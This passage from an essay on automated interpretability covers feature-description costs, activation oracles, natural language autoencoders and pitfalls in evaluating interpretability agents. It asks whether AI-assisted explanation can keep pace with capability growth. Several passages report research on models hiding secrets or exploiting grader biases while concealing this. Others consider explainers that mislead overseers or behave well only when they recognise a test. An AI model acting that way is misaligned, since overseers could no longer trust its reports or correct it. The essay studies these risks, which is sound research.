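| Paulo and colleagues | Slowest form of simulation, score only | $0.19 | $2.2 million |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that their agent would cost about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4. That seems too low, because at the prices they list, the roughly 17,000 tokens they measured per feature would cost at least $0.17, or about $2 million for the whole dictionary.

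A leading developer could afford any of these sums, at least for one layer. Explaining individual prompts may be harder to afford. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports an average of 4,188 feature activations per prompt in a one-billion-parameter model and 5,190 in a two-billion-parameter model. If each involved a new feature, describing them all would cost about $98 and $122 per prompt, respectively. The paper's method keeps only the 100 that matter most, which limits the cost to $2.35. Researchers can also reuse descriptions, so later prompts cost less.

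### Asking questions about activations

Pipelines and agents describe a feature by studying when it fires and what it does. Researchers can instead train a language model to read activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) do this with a copy of the subject model in *Activation Oracles*. They insert activations from the original model at placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt, then ask the copy a question in plain English, such as whether the text the original processed expresses a positive opinion.

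The oracle learns from three tasks with known answers. It answers questions about the subject model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The last task needs no human labels, so any text can provide training data. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with eight billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. The chips differed slightly, but training time seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the model's size.

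The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some models played a game of giving hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal. The oracle was right about these models 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But a simple prompting trick worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

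*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles are hard to evaluate partly because they could reconstruct the text the subject model was reading and answer from that. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about facts such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The text contained no answers, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. But the open models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

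Oracles often make wrong guesses without expressing uncertainty, because their training does not teach them to express it. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that simply rewording a question could raise or lower accuracy by about 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but identifies a better version of the word-prediction task as the likely source of the largest gains.

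*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model generally learns to explain its own activations better than a different model does, even a much more capable one. Researchers who want the best explainer may therefore have to train a new one for each model they study. The paper's training examples came from existing interpretability methods, so the explainers could also have learned those methods' mistakes.

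### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic has used in its audits, need neither questions nor correct answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the subject model together. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The two are scored together on variance explained, the same measure as the *R*² used for SAEs. If the text leaves out something important, the second copy cannot rebuild the activation well, so training rewards informative text. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. It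 rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. For one model with 27 billion parameters, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The second copy still rebuilt the activations almost as well, so it was probably relying on the text's ordinary meaning.

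But the text contains many false details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training even as the variance explained improved. For one passage about Korean historical records, the text named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Editing the autoencoder's text can test whether it describes something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Before the model began that line, the autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the text to mention a mouse and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the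 time, and some of the verses were garbled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the autoencoder in an audit with a known answer. They used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it did so. AI agents with the autoencoder could find the underlying cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, when the agents could search the right part of the training data, they found the relevant documents almost immediately and the autoencoder added nothing. An autoencoder for a later layer revealed some of the model's biases but not their common cause.

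The main obstacle to routine monitoring is the compute it requires. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. The researchers therefore sampled only 50 tokens per transcript when testing whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. In one scenario, this detected less suspicion than the model had openly written, because the sample mostly missed the relevant passage. Linear probes need little enough compute to run on every token, so the autoencoder is better suited to investigating cases that something else has flagged.

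An oracle or autoencoder can indicate that a model represents a rabbit, but neither tool explains the mechanism that produced that representation or how the model uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the first copy could make inferences of its own and describe things that the activation doesn't contain. Even so, Anthropic now prioritizes this kind of work over complete explanation.

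### Matching published answers

An obvious way to judge an interpretability agent is to see whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six circuits from earlier research. They told an agent which attention heads and neuron layers made up each circuit and asked it to work out what each part did.

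The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed three to five explanations at a time and designed experiments to test them, using about 14 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to a published one. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, though it seldom agreed with them completely. But a one-shot system, in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results, did about as well.

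That could mean that the extra experiments are useless, or that the test cannot detect their value. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the test, including that published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this would lose points because its answer would differ from the published one.

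Another reason is that Claude could give some of the answers from memory. When the researchers provided no data and asked about the circuit for identifying which of two people receives something, Claude listed individual attention heads and their roles. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of familiarity with that circuit.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions. Performance hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then dropped sharply, so Claude was using the data to some extent. Its success with heavily scrambled results could reflect either memory or skill at interpreting noisy data.

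Guessing is also often right when there are few possible answers. The published accounts divide each circuit into two to seven groups of parts, and with two groups, a random match is right half the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot system's between −0.09 and 0.02. Both systems found some real structure, though usually less than the experts had. The test does not measure whether the description of a group is correct.

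Researchers can also avoid memorised answers by building what is to be explained, as MAIA's developers did. Atkinson and Feucht describe another example, a pipeline called SASC, which was tested on identifying what artificial text detectors responded to. It was right for 88% of them, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could use. The 88% may be too high, because the text came from the same dataset as the answers. Artificial detectors may also be simpler than anything a network learns.

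### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scan covered so many small regions that some seemed to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Earlier studies had applied SAEs, probes and circuit-finding methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still found plausible explanations. The paper adds a small demonstration with a randomised language model and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the model's activations appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

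Automation makes such accidents more common because it tests so many possibilities. If researchers checked 12 million features for a link to deception and none had one, about 600,000 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Standard corrections for multiple tests can deal with that, but they don't help with the probe. It may have detected real traces of the words in the review, even though the random network cannot have learned to judge reviews.

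The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and ask whether the real one gives a clearly better result. If the real network beats all *B* randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is

*p* = 1 / (*B* + 1).

Twenty randomised versions are enough to bring *p* below 5%. The check is practical for large models because it requires no retraining, and researchers can randomise a single layer to save computing power. Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured features' effects on a model's output. Descriptions of real SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of features from a random SAE.

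A network can also have several incompatible explanations that all pass this check. Suppose two pathways can each produce the right answer. One researcher finds the first pathway, shows that it is sufficient and calls it the mechanism, and another does the same with the second. Switching off either pathway alone doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this kind of ambiguity is common in neural networks and that more data of the same kind cannot resolve it. Researchers need an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results, such as switching off both pathways at once.

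## Can automation keep understanding level with capability?

AI systems can already describe a feature for a fraction of a cent, run simple experiments on it and revise the description. Enough of this labour could offset the extra work that larger models bring. The amount needed depends on how quickly models grow and how much harder they become to explain with each increase in size.

### The condition for keeping level

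Suppose the leading model's size grows by a factor *G* each year, and the work needed to explain a model to a fixed standard is proportional to size^γ (gamma). Next year's model then takes *G*^γ times as much work as this year's. The explained share holds steady only if

growth factor of effort × growth factor of tool efficiency = *G*^γ.

Effort is the number of hours that people and AI systems spend on the leading model, and tool efficiency is how much they get done per hour on a model of a given size.

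If models tripled in size each year, the product of effort and tool efficiency would have to rise about 2.1-fold a year with a γ of 0.66, the exponent for neurons needed per token in the Gemma 3 family. With a γ of 1, it would have to triple. Neither figure is a forecast. Nobody has measured how many hours a larger model takes to explain, and the Gemma exponent counts neurons, which may not all be equally hard to understand. The table shows how the requirement compounds from year to year.

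| Period | Total rise needed if γ = 0.66 | Total rise needed if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |
| 5 years | 38-fold | 243-fold |
| 10 years | 1,400-fold | 59,000-fold |

By Wiblin's rough count, the number of interpretability researchers has doubled about every year, which nearly meets the easier condition even without better tools. But adding researchers could not by itself produce a 1,400-fold increase. Any shortfall also compounds from year to year. If effort times tool efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year when 2.1-fold is needed, the explained share falls from 40% to 8% in five years.

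Findings that carry over from one model to the next raise the explained share, but the same condition still applies, because the share shrinks if researchers add less to it with each new model.

### Capability without size

The condition is stated in terms of size because researchers have so far compared models by size. But the original worry was about capability, and developers can make a model more capable without making it larger.

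In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and model designs of different years. At a fixed computing budget, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 were worth 12 times as much computing power, and better model designs were worth 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times as much. Patel and Han tested only small models on fairly easy questions, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

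Training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, adds further capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Newer ones still scored higher, and the scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall.

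For interpretability, this has mixed effects. A model that improves without growing has no extra neurons to label. But it does more with the neurons it has, and long reasoning gives researchers more steps to explain. The condition therefore needs another factor, *H*, for the change in work at a given size:

growth factor of effort × growth factor of tool efficiency = *G*^γ × *H*.

If models stopped growing but new abilities doubled the work of understanding them each year, researchers would still have to double their output each year to keep up. *H* could also be below 1, as when Cammarata's retrained image recogniser became much easier to understand with no change in size.

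### The pace of capability research

Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders follow capability in other ways. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using pretraining loss as a general measure of progress.

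Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among) fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

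The steeper slope covers less than a year, and it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and put the accumulated research and unused computing power to use all at once. If so, the average since late 2022 is a better guide, at about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and that the sample of code is small.

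The sudden break also seems to be missing from two broader indices of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even without a sudden break, growth can accelerate, and in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

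Whether AI systems caused any of the acceleration is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

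Economists have also begun to estimate research productivity in AI itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability. They then calculate

return to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

The return to research effort is the ratio λ/β from the idea production function. The collected estimates put efficiency growth at 3-fold, 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year. Staff at leading developers has grown 2- to 3-fold a year, and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. If research effort triples each year, the return is 1 with the lowest efficiency estimate, since ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, and about 2.1 with the highest. Both values are below the return of about 5 for computer chips and well above the 0.3 for the US economy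 as a whole.

Research productivity in AI is falling extremely fast by Bloom and colleagues' measure. If efficiency keeps tripling every year while effort also triples, growth per unit of effort falls by two-thirds a year, compared with about 7% for chips. AI, the field that interpretability has to keep up with, is still progressing rapidly even as its research productivity falls.

The estimates are rough. Some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so the measured gain depends on the size of the model used for comparison. There is also weak evidence that researchers need to know more than they used to. Harrison (2024) found that the numbers of authors and references per AI paper had risen since 1983 (*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*), though a commenter pointed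 out that changing academic habits could explain both trends.

### AI systems as researchers

The best reason to think understanding can keep up is that AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises it.

| Tasks handed to OpenAI's agents | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
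|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The figure in OpenAI's previous report, in early September, was 3.1 (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

These numbers don't show that research is six times as fast, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, and researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

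Even fairly unproductive agents could make a large difference. If ten interpretability researchers each have 5.7 agent workdays a day, and an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's, together they do the work of about 16 people. If agent time then rises tenfold in a year, the same ten researchers do the work of 67, more than a fourfold increase without hiring anyone. That would satisfy both conditions in the first illustration.

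Explainers should also improve along with the models they explain. Suppose tool efficiency is proportional to the explainer's size raised to the power δ, and developers always use an explainer as large as the subject model. Effort then has to grow by a factor of only *G*^(γ−δ) a year. If *G* is 3, γ is 0.66 and δ is 0.3, effort has to grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. If δ is at least as large as γ, effort doesn't have to grow at all.

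Nobody has measured δ either. In the tests of automated descriptions, larger explainers usually did better, but often only slightly. Those tests mostly used fixed pipelines, which leave little room for a stronger model to improve the results. Agents that design their own experiments might benefit more from stronger models.

The computing power needed to explain models need not grow faster than the computing power needed to train them. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of training data, so if both triple, training takes nine times as much computing power. With γ at 1, explaining the larger model requires three times as many tokens from the explainer, and each token takes three times as much computing power if the explainer has also tripled in size. Explanation then takes nine times as much computing power too, which would just meet Christiano's requirement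 that a method's computing needs grow no faster than those of training. If γ is lower, explanation takes less computing power relative to training as models grow.

### The work left to people

Automation speeds up only the work that it takes over. If people still do a share *h* of the original work and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

If humans still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 9.2, and it can't exceed ten however fast the AI is. In the first illustration, the requirement rises tenfold in a little over three years if γ is 0.66, and in about two years if γ is 1. After that, understanding would start to fall behind again.

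The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth. Output depends on many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), sets how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 it can't make up for it at all. When σ is below 1, the tasks left to people limit the total, even if machines do everything else in unlimited amounts. It follows from their equation that, compared with people doing every task,

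largest possible gain = (1 / *h*)^(1 / (1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
| One tenth | 10-fold | 22-fold | 100-fold |
| One hundredth | 100-fold | 460-fold | 10,000-fold |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this as the reason Aghion and colleagues treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In their model, growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out.

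So the tenfold cap is the strictest case, because it assumes that researchers cannot use extra AI work to save any of their own time. In practice, they might let an agent run a hundred experiments, for example, instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, which gives some evidence of how strict the limit is. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa points out that if half of their work had been tasks other than coding, and they could skip none of those tasks, their code output could at most have doubled. So either the limit is looser than that, or much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa infers that AI has probably more than doubled researchers' productivity, though others at METR disagree.

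The share left to people can also shrink. For a 2.1-fold gain every year, that share would have to fall by about half each year if σ is 0, or by 30% if σ is 0.5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, "leading" means doing most of a task while a person supervises, and Claude itself did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that no task in the index was fully autonomous.

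The work that people still do may be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", although they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to generate key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. In interpretability, such judgements include which behaviour to worry about and whether an explanation is good enough to rely on.

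Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well extra labour can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. This bottleneck should limit interpretability less than it limits capability research, because many interpretability experiments only run an existing model, while testing a new training method requires training models.

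### Cheap explanations and weak tests

Automation might also repeat the experience of the drug industry, where screening became far cheaper but did not yield more drugs because the tests predicted too poorly which compounds would work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a program run faster. It is much harder to check whether an explanation of a network is true and complete enough to rely on.

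Automatic tests can miss a lot. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of a set of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the projects' tests. Errors in interpretability could also accumulate, because an explanation of a circuit depends on descriptions of several parts. If ten descriptions each have a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

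The comparison with drugs is too pessimistic in one respect. A drug company waits years to learn whether a laboratory test predicted a drug's effect in patients, but interpretability researchers can build a network with a known mechanism and see within days whether their tests identify the right explanation. AI agents could do much of this work. But developers may use the extra labour to produce more explanations, which are easy to count, and neglect the tests.

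### Trusting the explainer

An automated explainer can be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Anyone with the training can check each step of a proof, and OpenAI had published computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. A written description of what a neuron does has no such steps, so its errors are harder to catch.

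An explainer might also mislead people deliberately, for example to protect a model with similar aims. This is more worrying because models tend to explain their own activations better than other models can, so the most accurate explainer may be a copy of the subject, with the same hidden faults. In a November 2026 study included in METR's list of notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability. An explainer with that ability might behave well only when it recognises a test, though the study doesn't show that any model would do so.

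Researchers can check an explainer's report by intervening on the network to test the claimed mechanism, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped the Texas features for California ones. But this test can't reveal what the explainer left out, and such an omission could hide a dangerous behaviour.

To catch omissions, researchers could hide behaviours in a model and count how many the explainer finds, or compare reports from explainers built by different companies. Older, less capable models that people have more reason to trust could do some of the checking. These checks are weaker if the explainer can detect when it is being tested, or if different explainers have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

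People could check only a tiny part of the output themselves. As a rough comparison, IT之家 reports that when Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, automated systems select about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and people review about 50 of them.

### Explanations no person can follow

Suppose AI systems explained a leading model correctly, but the explanation ran to millions of pages and used concepts people don't have. Whether this would count as understanding depends on what people want the explanation for.

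People may not need to follow the argument that rules out a behaviour, because they can rely on a long proof if a simple, trusted program has checked every step. They do need to understand the statement being proved. "This model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent" is easy to understand but hard to turn into a precise claim about a network's outputs, because someone must define which outputs count as instructions. An AI system could help write the definition, but people would still have to decide whether it captured what they intended.

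An explanation can also be useful if people can ask questions about it without reading all of it. Someone investigating an incident might ask why a model attacked a server, receive a one-page answer, and then ask for the evidence behind any sentence. The AI system writes that answer, so the reader again depends on its honesty and on the tests of its claims.

If the aim is for people to know how the model works, an explanation that nobody can follow fails. People would learn no more about a model's mechanism from an AI system that merely predicts its behaviour than users of Jonas and Kording's simulator learn about the chip. Automation could therefore keep up with capability by the strictest of the four standards, predicting and ruling out behaviour, while people's understanding fell further behind.

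### Faster capability research

Even if automated interpretability works, the same AI systems also speed up capability research. If they make models grow *a* times as fast, in the sense that what used to take *a* years now takes one, the requirement becomes

growth factor of effort × growth factor of tool efficiency = *G*^(*a*γ).

If *G* is 3, γ is 0.66 and *a* is 1.9 (the speed-up METR found at Anthropic), effort times tool efficiency must rise about fourfold a year instead of 2.1-fold. This is only another illustration, because METR measured test results and not model size.

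Capability research may gain more from AI than interpretability does. It has easily measured scores, such as pretraining loss, that agents can try to improve around the clock, and companies have strong commercial reasons to assign most of their agents to it. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if a one-point rise on a common capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, though it seems to be rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that this self-sustaining process could begin before any acceleration became visible.

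Companies choose how to divide AI labour, however, and could give more of it to interpretability. They could also slow capability growth to the pace of progress in understanding. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Developers who had reached a limit on loss could therefore keep improving their models through reinforcement learning. If Ivanov's result for open models also holds for the leading ones, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. In the first illustration, halving the pace of growth would reduce the yearly requirement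 from 2.1-fold to about 1.4-fold, provided that the extra reinforcement learning didn't make the models harder to explain. Developers would also need to be able to tell when they had reached the milestone, and interpretability has no agreed measure of how well anyone understands a model.
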